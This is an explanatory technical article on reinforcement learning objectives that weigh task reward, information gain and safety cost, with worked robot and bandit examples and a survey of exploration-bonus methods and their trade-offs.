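# Combining task reward, information gain and safety costs in reinforcement learning objectives

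## The three quantities and the objective that joins them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent's environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that grades the result. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robots and language models.

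A reinforcement learning agent often has to learn about its environment and avoid harm as well as earn task reward. A warehouse robot, for example, should deliver its parcels, but it doesn't know at first how its wheels grip the floor, and it should not hit anybody while it finds out. Braking hard is the quickest way to learn how it brakes, but this delays the delivery and may tip the load. Because the agent can take only one action at a time, its designer has to decide how to combine progress, learning and safety when choosing each action. The simplest way is to use a weighted sum.

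### The vocabulary

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the robot's position and speed, and an action is a move available to the agent in that state. A policy π is the rule that picks an action, or gives each action a probability, in every state. Task reward, which many papers call extrinsic reward, is the number that the environment or the designer gives for progress on the task. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment onwards, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and as 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy.

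Some agents also learn a model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) trains such a model and keeps a posterior over it, meaning a probability distribution over candidate models given the data so far. For a slot machine with an unknown payout rate, the distribution over rates may be flat before the first play and narrowly peaked after several hundred. The width of that distribution is epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that more data would remove. The randomness of each play remains, however well the player knows the rate. For large problems, researchers usually train several neural networks and use their disagreement as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

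Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about a chosen unknown, called the learning target, from an observation. The target might be the whole environment, a single fault in one wheel, or only the identity of the best policy, and an action that is very informative about one of these can be useless for learning about another. Its unit here is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. Settling a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers gives an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. When the agent adds information gain to the task reward, it is using information gain as an intrinsic reward, which is a reward the agent computes for itself.

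Safety cost is a number assigned to each harmful or risky event and kept separate from the task reward. *SafeDojo* (2026), a training method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions from camera images, uses one component to score predicted video frames for progress on the instruction and another to predict the probability of unsafe contact at each step. A single number would make it hard to distinguish a robot arm that makes good progress but knocks into things from one that touches nothing and leaves the job undone.

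### The weighted sum

Write R(π) for the expected return in task reward under a policy, I(π) for its expected information gain and C(π) for its expected safety cost. The general objective is then to choose the policy that maximises

J(π) = R(π) + β · I(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

Here d is the cost limit, the highest safety cost the designer will accept. The information weight β converts information gain into task reward, in units of reward per nat. With β = 1, the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers is worth 0.69 units of task reward. The safety multiplier λ converts safety cost into task reward in the same way. If one unit of cost stands for one fall, λ = 2 makes a fall as bad as losing two units of reward.

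While λ is fixed, the limit d does not affect behaviour, because the term λd adds the same amount to every policy's score. The limit affects behaviour once the training procedure adjusts λ, raising it when the cost exceeds d and lowering it when the cost is below d.

β and λ carry units, so their values are meaningful only relative to the scales of the quantities they multiply. If a designer rewards each delivery with 10 points instead of 1 and changes nothing else, the effective weights on information and safety fall to a tenth. Sukhija and colleagues had a similar problem with their method's two exploration bonuses, one for information gain and one for randomness in the choice of action. A single weight originally applied to both, but they split it in two because the bonuses generally differ in magnitude. They also observe that a good balance between task reward and intrinsic reward often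 depends on the task, so a value of β that worked in one paper is weak evidence about the right value in another.

Banerjee and Goan (2026), in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, propose an objective that adds weighted information gain about the robot's dynamics to task reward and subtracts weighted risk. In their example, a four-legged wheeled robot starts to drift after a wheel comes loose on the way to its goal. The controller cannot determine whether its position estimate is wrong or the robot's mechanics have changed, because estimating either one requires knowing the other. The weight on information gain therefore rises with a measure of how entangled the two uncertainties are. When the measure is high, the robot stops heading for the goal and makes diagnostic moves, such as deliberately shifting its body weight, to find the faulty wheel. When the measure falls, the weight on information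 gain falls towards zero and the robot heads for the goal again.

Researchers also combine the three quantities without hand-set weights. One approach, known as a constrained Markov decision process, maximises reward among policies whose cost stays within the limit d. Another picks the action with the least regret relative to the information gained, where regret is the reward lost by not following the best policy. A third trains in stages, first exploring with the task reward switched off and then pursuing the task. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) mixes these approaches. Its method adds an uncertainty bonus to the task reward but leaves safety cost out of the sum, and instead hands control to a cautious fallback policy whenever the predicted cost would reach the limit.

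The weighted sum is convenient for comparing these methods, since each can be read, at least roughly, as a rule for setting its weights. Methods that impose a limit find λ during training. Methods that use a ratio set a new β at every decision. Training in stages amounts to using a very large β that drops to zero at a fixed time.

### One decision under four sets of weights

A constructed example with a single decision shows the effect of the weights. One of a delivery robot's two front wheels is slightly loose, and it is equally likely to be the left or the right. The fault is harmless at ordinary speed on a level floor. The robot can keep driving (the default), shift its weight a little and watch the drift (the gentle probe), or swerve hard (the aggressive probe). A prompt delivery earns a task reward of 1.00, and both probes delay the delivery. One unit of safety cost is one fall, so a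 cost of 0.20 means a one-in-five chance of falling.

The swerve identifies the wheel with certainty, so it yields all 0.69 nats. The gentle probe points to the wrong wheel about 13% of the time, so it leaves the robot 87% confident in one answer. About 0.39 nats of uncertainty remain, which means the probe yields about 0.30 nats. The scores below set d to zero, with the highest-scoring action for each pair of weights in bold.

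| Action | Task reward | Information (nats) | Safety cost | Score at β = 0, λ = 0 | Score at β = 1, λ = 0 | Score at β = 1, λ = 2 | Score at β = 1, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |
| Gentle probe | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.95 |
| Aggressive probe | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.70 | **1.39** | 0.99 | −0.61 |

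The robot, the floor and the fault are the same in every column, but changing the weights produces three different behaviours. A robot that scores only task reward drives on and never learns which wheel is loose. If it also values information, it swerves. Adding a penalty of two units of reward for a fall makes it choose the gentle probe instead. With a penalty of ten, it drives on again without learning which wheel is loose.

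With β held at 1, the swerve scores highest when λ is below about 1.33, the gentle probe when λ is between there and 7.5, and the default when λ is higher. With λ at zero, no value of β selects the gentle probe, so a designer can't get moderate exploration by choosing a moderate β. The robot switches directly from driving on to swerving as β rises past about 0.43. This is because the gentle probe gives up half as much reward as the swerve but gets less than half the information, so it can score highest only when falls are penalized.

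A safety multiplier of 10 is strict only relative to the information weight β. Once β exceeds 5, the objective again favors the swerve, despite its one-in-five chance of a fall. In any scheme where the information weight grows with uncertainty, a fixed λ would therefore constrain the robot least when it is most uncertain. Banerjee and Goan raise the safety penalty along with the information weight, and the arithmetic suggests that this is necessary.

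The numbers in the table are invented, but experiments also show that riskier actions yield more information. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) tracked cumulative information gain while a learner explored an unknown system under safety thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and with no threshold. Looser thresholds allowed more aggressive exploration, which made information gain faster.

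### Weights that state an aim and weights that help the agent learn

The weights β and λ usually do different jobs in the formula. Setting λ = 2 means judging a fall to be as bad as two lost deliveries. Setting β = 1 rarely reflects such a judgement, because the owner of a delivery robot cares whether it knows about its wheel only if that knowledge leads to better or safer deliveries later. The bonus is included because the robot might never learn about the wheel without it.

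One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that somebody tells the agent the answer. None of the three actions would then give it any information, and the owner would have lost nothing. A fall would still be possible and still worth avoiding.

The same difference appears when the robot repeats the decision. Suppose the robot, with β = 1 and λ = 2, makes the gentle probe. A second gentle probe would yield only about 0.15 nats, for a score of 0.96, and a swerve could yield at most the remaining 0.39 nats, for a score of 0.69. The default still scores 1.00, so the robot goes back to delivering parcels. The information term shrinks as the robot learns, but the safety term for a swerve stays the same because every swerve carries the same one-in-five risk.

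Researchers drew this distinction well before they applied it to safety. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis separate the designer's goals from the rewards built into the agent, and treat the choice of those rewards as a separate optimisation problem. They argue that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of an agent with limited abilities. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues distinguish the objective reward function, which evaluates the agent's behaviour, from a possibly different reward function that guides it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which examines whether a single reward signal can express every goal, allows for the same split. It also lets the designer observe more than the agent does, which is common in safety problems. For example, a person across the room may see a near miss that a robot's sensors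 do not register.

A bonus that aids learning can also distort what the agent learns. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball. The bonus is meant to teach the agent to play, but the agent may learn to touch the ball over and over instead of trying to win. A designer can avoid this by assigning a number Φ to every state and adding γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward at each step. The added terms cancel along the way and leave only a constant that does not depend on the policy, so the best policy is the same with or without the bonus. A bonus for information gain does not generally have this form, but its distortion is limited because the bonus shrinks. As Sukhija and colleagues note, unexplored regions become less informative once the agent has visited them.

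Information is sometimes more than an aid. In active learning it is the goal, because the designer wants to map an unknown function with few measurements. Banerjee and Goan argue that safety provides another such case, because knowing the dynamics now prevents accidents later. In one setting of their simulated two-legged walker, hiding sensors alone cut performance by 19% and altering the dynamics alone cut it by 27%, but doing both cut it by 77%, far more than the 46% expected if the two effects simply added. A clear effect of this kind appeared in only about 13% of their 120 configurations, and the experiment measured the damage from ignorance, not the benefit of an information bonus. The result gives some reason to think that β can serve safety, but it does not show how large β should be.

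The distinction determines which quantities count in the final evaluation. The score for a finished delivery robot should include task reward and safety cost but not information gain, since a robot that has learned what it needs should stop collecting information. Safety cost also counts during training, because a fall in the first week does as much damage as a fall in the last. In their problem statement, Wendl and colleagues tolerate poor performance while the agent learns but require every policy it tries during training to stay within the cost limit.

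## Information gain and the other exploration rewards

In the delivery-robot example, the gentle probe was worth 0.30 nats and the hard swerve 0.69. Both numbers come from entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. An unknown X that takes the value x with probability p(x) has entropy

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

Entropy is zero when one value is certain and highest when all values are equally likely. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of its two front wheels being the loose one, so the entropy of its belief is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

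The mutual information between X and an observation Y is the average fall in entropy that Y brings:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains after the observation, averaged over the possible observations. The swerve removes all uncertainty, so its information gain is the full 0.69 nats. The gentle probe points to the wrong wheel in about 13.3% of cases, so the remaining entropy is −(0.867 ln 0.867 + 0.133 ln 0.133) = 0.39 nats. Its information gain is therefore 0.69 − 0.39 = 0.30 nats.

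Information gain is an average over possible observations, so a single observation can leave the agent less certain than before. Suppose the first gentle probe makes the robot 87% confident that the left wheel is loose. There is a 23% chance that a second probe will point to the right wheel instead, in which case the two results cancel and the entropy rises from 0.39 back to 0.69 nats. In the other 77% of cases, it falls to 0.11 nats. The average entropy after the second probe is 0.24 nats, so the information gain is only about 0.15 nats.

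Statisticians used information gain long before reinforcement learning researchers did. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) built on Claude Shannon's work to measure how much information an experiment provides relative to a prior belief. He applied the measure to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach decisions.

### Estimating information gain from a model

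A robot that is choosing between actions needs to know the information gain before it acts. Computing it directly would mean imagining every possible outcome and updating the agent's beliefs for each one. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by using the symmetry of mutual information. What the next state would tell the agent about its model equals what the model would tell it about the next state:

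information gain = entropy of the overall prediction − average entropy of each candidate model's prediction

The first term is the total uncertainty about what will happen next. The second is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew which model was right. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the epistemic uncertainty.

This has a simple form when everything is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve. Say the agent's belief about the next value has variance v and the measurement adds noise with variance σ². The information gain is then

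½ ln(1 + v/σ²)

A measurement yields 0.35 nats of information if the model variance equals the noise variance, and 0.005 nats if the model variance is a hundredth of the noise variance. A Gaussian process gives a Gaussian belief about an unknown function's value at every point, so it supplies the model variance v directly.

In *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023) add up one such term for every step of an episode and every dimension of the state, and prove that the total is at least the true information gain. A single term is exact for a Gaussian belief with Gaussian noise of known variance, but a sum over several steps usually counts some information twice. For example, measuring the same spot twice when v = σ² gives a sum of 0.69 nats, but the two measurements together yield only ½ ln 3, or 0.55. The formula is also only an upper bound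 when the belief isn't Gaussian, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance.

An upper bound is still useful because information gain can't be negative, so a bound of zero means there is nothing left to learn. A high bound is weaker evidence that much remains to be learned, since the true gain may be much lower. *MaxInfoRL*, by Sukhija and colleagues, uses the same expression without the factor of one half, which doubles the effective weight on information.

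The same subtraction measures, in nats, the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of neural networks that learn the same prediction task. The information gain is approximately the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Suppose four networks predict whether a robot will drift left or right. If each gives both outcomes a 50% chance, both terms are 0.69 nats and the estimate is zero, because all four networks predict the same 50% chances. If two networks give left a 100% chance and the other two give right a 100% chance, the averaged prediction is the same as before, but each network's own entropy is zero, so the estimate is 0.69 nats.

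This estimate can't exceed ln M for an ensemble of M networks, or 1.61 nats for five networks, however little the agent has learned. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) uses a simpler reward, the variance of five networks' predictions. Variance isn't measured in nats, so a β chosen for one of these rewards doesn't carry over to the other.

### Choosing what to learn about

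The swerve gives the robot 0.69 nats of information about which wheel is loose but none about how to make the delivery, because driving on is the best way to deliver the parcel whichever wheel it is. If the learning target were the best action instead of the wheel, all three actions would have an information gain of zero and the robot would drive on. Information about the best action can never exceed information about the environment, because the environment determines which action is best.

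Methods differ in what they gather information about. Sukhija and colleagues (2023) try to learn the whole dynamics, meaning the effect of every action in every reachable state. They want a model that can be used to plan for several later tasks without further training, and they tested their method on simulated systems with 2 to 58 state dimensions. In Bayesian optimisation, where the aim is to find the highest point of an unknown function, some methods instead gather information about the location of that point.

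Mehta and Neiswanger argue that an agent with one known task wastes data by learning the whole dynamics, because the best policy will never visit large parts of the environment. They instead aim to learn the optimal trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that the best policy would produce. The method they describe could take measurements at any state without first moving the agent there.

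Mehta, Char and colleagues, in *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory* (2022), extended the idea to agents that have to travel to the states they want to learn about. The agent draws several versions of the dynamics from its current beliefs and plans a near-optimal trajectory in each. For each route it might take, it then computes how much more certain its predictions along that route would be if it knew the optimal trajectory. Because mutual information is symmetric, this is also how much the agent expects to learn about the optimal trajectory by taking the route. The agent takes the first action of the most informative route and plans again. Task reward isn't added to the score during exploration and affects it only by determining which trajectory is optimal.

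The researchers compared this method with variants that used the same Gaussian process model and planner. One sums the gain of each step instead of computing the joint gain for the whole route, one targets the whole dynamics, and one maximizes only task reward. The table gives the median number of samples, over five runs, that each method needed to match a controller with access to the true dynamics. A ">" means that the median run had not matched that controller by the end of training.

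| Task | Optimal trajectory, joint gain | Optimal trajectory, summed gain | Whole dynamics | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 21 | 36 | 36 | 46 |
| Cart and pole | 131 | 141 | 161 | 201 |
| Plasma pressure | 46 | 76 | 276 | 76 |
| Plasma pressure and rotation | 201 | >500 | >500 | >500 |
| Robot arm | 251 | >400 | >1,000 | 751 |

Targeting information about the optimal trajectory took the fewest samples on every task. Targeting the whole dynamics was worse than having no information term on plasma pressure and the robot arm, so a badly chosen target can be worse than none. The joint calculation also beat the sum on every task, which suggests that double counting matters in practice, although the summed version's run on the robot arm stopped early because it was taking too long.

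The accuracy of the learned models supports the same explanation. The agent that learned about the optimal trajectory had the most accurate model at the points its controller visited, but not at randomly chosen points. However, these problems are small, with at most ten state dimensions, and the method needs a lot of computation for each decision. A reward-seeking planner that used an ensemble of neural networks also solved the hardest plasma task, after 400 samples, so the failures in that row may be partly due to the Gaussian process model the variants shared.

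### Other ways to reward exploration

Information gain is one of several intrinsic rewards, and for decades it was among the hardest to compute. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a simpler one, which rewards the agent for errors in its own predictions. His later reward, compression progress, is for improvement in the agent's model instead of error. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an agent that compresses its whole history with its old model and again with its updated one, and is rewarded by the reduction in length. Random noise can't be compressed, so in principle it produces no reward.

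In 2016, VIME brought information gain to neural networks and, according to Caron and colleagues, was the first method to use a bonus of this kind. It computed the bonus one step at a time, using a network that keeps approximate probabilities over its own weights, and this calculation was slow. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) rewards the agent for reaching states that are surprising under a learned model, describes this approach as simple and scalable, and analyses its speedup over VIME. Another line of work from 2017, often called curiosity, returned to prediction error but measured it only on features that the agent's actions can influence.

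These rewards differ in the noisy-TV problem, where an agent encounters a screen of random noise. The screen never shows anything useful, and its next image is always unpredictable.

| Reward | What earns it | What happens in front of the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | A gap between the predicted and actual observation | Stays high for ever, since the best prediction is only an average image |
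| Visit count | A state with few earlier visits, for example 1/√N after N visits | Stays high while the images are new and falls if they repeat |
| Random network distillation | A trained network's error in copying the output of a fixed, random network | Falls once the trained network can copy outputs for noise images, which may take a long time |
| Policy entropy | Randomness in the agent's own choice of actions | The screen makes no difference |
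| Empowerment | Mutual information between the agent's actions and what it observes later | Zero if the agent can't affect the screen, but permanent if it can |
| Information gain | An expected fall in uncertainty about the learning target | Falls to zero once the agent knows how the noise is distributed |

Unlike the other exploration rewards, policy entropy doesn't measure what the agent knows. Many algorithms use it to keep the agent trying different actions. In *MaxInfoRL*, Sukhija and colleagues add it to information gain and show that the sum equals the joint entropy of the action and the outcome, minus the entropy of the noise. They can drop the noise term because they assume the noise is equally strong everywhere. If some places were noisier than others, dropping it would make the agent seek out noise again.

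Count bonuses and information gain also overlap. Caron and colleagues cite a 2016 result that a count bonus can be interpreted as information gain for a model of how often each observation occurs. Those frequencies may have little to do with how the environment responds to actions.

### What the best policy does with a noisy screen

An agent may stare at a screen because its reward favours doing so, or because its learning algorithm hasn't yet found anything better. Viteri and colleagues isolate the first cause by working out the best possible policy for each reward. In their example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup the agent permanently chooses between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off a display. Play mode keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours by a rule the agent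 already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes, so inspection is strictly better for learning.

With a reward for surprising observations, every optimal policy skips inspection, however little the agent discounts the future. A count bonus has the same result when the agent plans at least 64 steps ahead. Empowerment also favours the display, because button presses change the digits. With information gain, every optimal policy inspects for any discount factor γ below 1.

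That success depends on the discount. If later rewards count as much as early ones, every policy earns the same total of 1.39 nats. An agent that skips inspection can wait, and after a long silence it is nearly certain that the alarm will never ring. It can't rule out a later alarm, but the remaining probability is too small to affect the total. The policies tie because there are infinitely many possible delays. For a finite set of environments, each with a positive prior probability, the researchers prove that undiscounted information gain always ranks a strictly more informative policy higher.

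They also show why a reward for changes in belief has to use the right measure of change. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between learning four yes-or-no answers at once and learning three of them one at a time. If the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, learning all four at once earns 1.875, while learning three separately earns 1 each, for a total of 3. The agent would therefore choose to learn less. Information gain avoids this mistake because successive gains add up to the total fall in entropy, which is 2.77 nats for four answers and 2.08 for three.

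### Why ensembles can still be fooled

These results assume that the agent can compute its information gain exactly, but most agents estimate it with ensembles. Pathak and colleagues tested ensemble disagreement with handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to another 0, and a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough examples, disagreement fell to almost zero for both, while prediction error stayed higher for the random transitions. In a simulated maze with a television whose channels the agent could change, an agent rewarded for disagreement did better than one rewarded for prediction error. Without the television, the two did about equally well.

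Networks can need many examples before they agree about a noisy outcome. The average of n readings with noise variance σ² has a variance of σ²/n, and networks that train on different samples of those readings will disagree by roughly that amount. A reward for raw disagreement is therefore larger where the noise is stronger. Information gain divides the variance of the average by the noise variance, so after n readings the next one provides about ½ ln(1 + 1/n) nats. After 100 readings that is about 0.005 nats, however strong the noise. The agent has to estimate the noise variance correctly for this to work, and if it underestimates the noise, it will overestimate the information gain.

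Images cause a further problem because a noisy screen in view makes every observation new to the networks. They may keep disagreeing about such inputs long after there is nothing left to learn from them. The networks in an ensemble can also all make the same wrong prediction, in which case the agent gets no reward for discovering the error. Pathak and colleagues reduce this risk by giving each network different starting weights and a different random sample of the data.

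Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured the damage in a task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They added a control that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers, and recorded how much of the range of positions and speeds each method visited over five runs. Adding the control reduced coverage from 91% to 61% with an ensemble, from 46% to 28% with random network distillation, and from 91% to 13% with prediction error on learned features. Any method would probably have lost some coverage, because the car missed a step of movement each time the control was used.

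Their own method rewards learning progress, which is close to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement. A second network estimates the model's error before its latest update, and the reward is that estimate minus the current error. For pure noise the two errors are about equal, so the reward averages out near zero. With noise, coverage fell from 77% to 67%, the smallest drop of any method they tested. But the ensemble explored more when there was no noise, and the gap between 67% and 61% is small compared with the variation between runs.

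Hou and colleagues also relate learning progress to information gain. Under their assumptions, the learning-progress reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and one is zero exactly when the other is. The two need not be proportional, so an agent could still rank two informative actions in the wrong order.

Researchers have not recently settled on one exploration reward. In 2025, Caron and colleagues used expected information gain from Gaussian processes, ensembles and related models, and Hou and colleagues compared learning progress with ensembles, random network distillation and rewards for novelty within an episode. In 2026, Wendl and colleagues used a bonus for model uncertainty in work on safe exploration, and Banerjee and Goan proposed rewarding information gain about a robot's dynamics. Viteri and colleagues propose scoring a policy by how well its data can substitute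 for the data other policies would have collected. This score always rewards a strict improvement in exploration, but no general algorithm can compute it. In small planning problems, a simplified version beat a standard belief-based reward in 18 of 22 cases, though there were no wins on an earlier benchmark.

### A reward that shrinks as the agent learns

Caron and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the information bonus goes to zero as data accumulate and that the agent's value function approaches the one it would have with task reward alone.

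The decline can be very slow. For one family of Gaussian process models, Caron and colleagues give a rate of n^(−1/(2 + D/α)), where n is the number of samples, D is the number of input dimensions and α measures how smooth the dynamics are. With α = 2, halving the bonus takes 16 times as much data when D = 4 and 4,096 times as much when D = 20. This rate assumes that the agent does not direct its exploration, so the bonus may decline faster for an agent that chooses its data well.

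A shrinking reward also conflicts with standard value learning's assumption that the same action in the same state always has the same expected reward. Learning algorithms often store past experience and reuse it. At β = 1 and λ = 2, the delivery robot should probe gently once and then drive on. But if it stores the first probe with its full bonus and relies on that record, it will still value probing above driving on and will keep probing.

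One remedy is to recompute the bonus as the model changes. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) describes its reward as non-stationary for this reason. The method trains its exploration policy on imagined sequences of states, so it can compute the bonus from the current ensemble's disagreement without collecting new data. In *MaxInfoRL*, Sukhija and colleagues treat the bonus as an ordinary reward and say this simplification works very well in practice.

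Recomputing the bonus between updates doesn't fix the problem within a single plan. If a route passes the same place twice, the agent will learn less from the second visit, but a reward that depends only on the current state and action will be the same for both. Mehta and colleagues instead score the whole route together. A more general solution is to include the agent's beliefs in the state, so that "at the junction, knowing nothing about the wheel" and "at the junction, 87% sure it's the left one" are different states, each with a fixed expected information gain. There are usually far too many possible beliefs for this to be practical, so most methods accept some error in the value of information.

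## What information is worth to a reward-seeking agent

An agent that includes its beliefs in the state, and plans exactly over how those beliefs will change, doesn't need an information bonus. Researchers call such an agent a Bayes-adaptive planner. Its value function obeys

V(s, b, k) = max over actions of E[ r + V(s′, b′, k − 1) ]

Here s is the state, b is the agent's belief about the environment, k is the number of steps left, and s′ and b′ are the state and belief after the next observation. The formula has no term for information. An observation matters because it changes the agent's belief from b to b′, which changes what the agent does later and how much task reward it earns.

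Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) state in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* that information is a means of maximising reward, not an end in itself. If the planner has a sound prior and its owner cares only about task reward, the plan already includes the full value of information, so adding an information bonus would count that value twice.

### A planner that needs no bonus

*Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2026) illustrates this with a small bandit problem, in which there is a single state and the agent repeatedly chooses among the same actions. The environment stays in one of two modes for all 500 steps. The agent has already learned from a fixed set of old data, and in the hardest version of the problem, that data leads it to assign a probability of only 0.0066 to the rare mode.

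| Action | Reward in the common mode | Reward in the rare mode | Reveals the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
| Rare-mode action | 0.20 | 2.00 | Yes |
| Probe | 0.85 | 1.85 | Yes |

The probe yields 0.15 less reward than the best action in either mode, but after using it once, the agent knows which mode it is in.

An exact planner can calculate whether probing is worthwhile. Playing the default loses one unit per step if the mode is rare, so the expected loss is 0.0066 per step, or 3.3 over 500 steps. Probing once and then playing the best action loses 0.15 in total. The planner therefore probes at the first step. It would do the same in any version of the problem with at least 23 steps, because the expected loss from playing the default would then exceed 0.15.

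The value of a nat of information can be calculated from the same numbers. The entropy of the mode is 0.040 nats. With 499 steps left, knowing the mode raises expected later reward by about 3.29, or 83 units of reward per nat. With 22 steps left, a nat is worth about 3.7 units, and after the last step it is worth nothing. No fixed information weight β can match these values, because they depend on how long the agent has left to use what it learns.

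With only ten steps in total, the probe gives up 0.143 of expected reward at once and gains 0.059 over the remaining nine steps, so the planner rightly keeps to the default. A bonus with β above about 2.1 would make the same planner probe, reducing its expected total reward by 0.084.

### Where the premises fail

The argument against a bonus is sound, but few agents satisfy its premises, the first of which is exact planning. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2017) treats the Bayes-optimal policy as the ideal but notes that computing or even storing it is generally infeasible. Consider ten slot machines that each pay 0 or 1. The agent's belief depends on the number of wins and losses at each machine, and after 1,000 plays there are about 10⁴⁰ possible records. The Gittins index gives the optimal policy for independent machines when the horizon is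 infinite and rewards are discounted, but it doesn't solve the problem when the number of plays is fixed.

Planning only one observation ahead takes much less computation. The knowledge-gradient rule estimates how much the next observation would improve the agent's best choice, multiplies this by the number of steps left, and adds the result to the expected immediate reward. This works in the rare-mode bandit because one probe resolves the uncertainty, but it fails when the agent needs several observations to improve its choice.

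Russo and Van Roy give an example with two actions. The agent knows that one pays off half the time. The other pays off three quarters of the time with probability p, and one quarter of the time otherwise. If p is 0.2, a single success with the unknown action raises the agent's estimate of its payoff rate to 0.46, which is still below 0.5, so the rule gives that observation no value. Two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 0.60 and change the choice, but the agent never tries the action, and it loses an average of 0.05 per step forever. Information gain does assign value to the first trial, which yields 0.085 nats about which action is better, even though the result can't change the next choice.

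A bonus can therefore stand in for planning that the agent can't do, but it is a poorer substitute for a sound prior. Suppose the rare mode occurs in one problem out of 20, but the agent's prior gives it a probability of 0.0001. An exact planner would not probe in any problem shorter than about 1,500 steps, although probing is worthwhile in any problem longer than three steps. The wrong prior makes the planner's estimate of the value of probing 500 times too small and the information gain about 190 times too small, so a bonus computed from the same belief has most of the same error. If the prior rules out the rare mode, the estimated value and the information gain are both zero. A bonus for rarely tried actions doesn't depend on the prior, so it would still favour the probe, though it would favour any other untried action just as much.

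The remaining premise is that the owner cares only about the present task. Some researchers treat information as a separate goal, often because the agent will face other tasks later. *Online Pareto-Optimal Decision-Making for Complex Tasks using Active Inference* (Amorese, Wakayama and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that repeatedly washes and dries dishes. Lifting them onto a drying rack is quick but might break them, and drying them near the floor is slow but safe. The user prefers one balance of time and risk, but may also want the robot to learn the other efficient balances, since a restaurant that is busy today may be quiet tomorrow. The paper calls achieving the preferred balance and learning the others "arguably perpendicular". In such a case, β represents a real preference about how much of today's performance the user would give up to learn more about the alternatives.

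In principle, a reward-only objective can account for later tasks. If the designer lists them in the reward with their probabilities, an exact planner will value information for its use in all of them. But a designer who wants a general-purpose model of the environment usually wants it because no such list exists.

Treating information as a goal can also reduce reward if the learning target is too broad. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, a shop can show a customer any selection of its products. The customer values the favourite at 1, the second choice at 1/2, the third at 1/3 and so on. The shop doesn't know the order, but the best selection is always the full range, because the customer then picks the favourite. An agent that also values information about the whole ranking will hide the favourite to discover the second choice, then hide both to discover the third. With 100 products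 and β = 0.2, it does this for nine rounds and loses about 7.1 units of reward. The full ranking contains 364 nats of information, none of which affects what the shop should display.

### Regret per unit of information

Russo and Van Roy's own rule, information-directed sampling, does not try to calculate what information will eventually be worth. It compares the reward that a choice gives up now with what the choice reveals about which action is best. Write Δ(π) for the expected regret of one step under policy π, and g(π) for the information gain about the best action. The rule chooses the policy with the smallest information ratio:

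Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π)

The square reflects how hard it is to tell similar actions apart. If one action is worse than another by a small amount δ, each trial of the worse action loses δ in reward and yields information roughly proportional to δ². As δ shrinks, squared regret per nat therefore stays roughly constant, while plain regret per nat grows without limit.

A low ratio at every step guarantees low total regret. By definition, the regret at step t equals √(Ψₜ · gₜ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the sum of these square roots is at most the square root of ΣΨₜ times Σgₜ. The expected information gains can't add up to more than H(A*), the initial entropy of the best action, because the agent can't remove more uncertainty than it starts with. Over T steps, therefore,

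total expected regret ≤ √(average Ψ · H(A*) · T)

For rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy show that the smallest available ratio is at most half the number of actions. It is at most 1/2 when every action also reveals the rewards the other actions would have given. With ten equally promising actions and 1,000 steps, the first limit gives a regret bound of √(5 × 2.30 × 1,000), or about 107. In their simulations of such a problem, with rewards of 0 or 1, the rule's average regret was 18.0.

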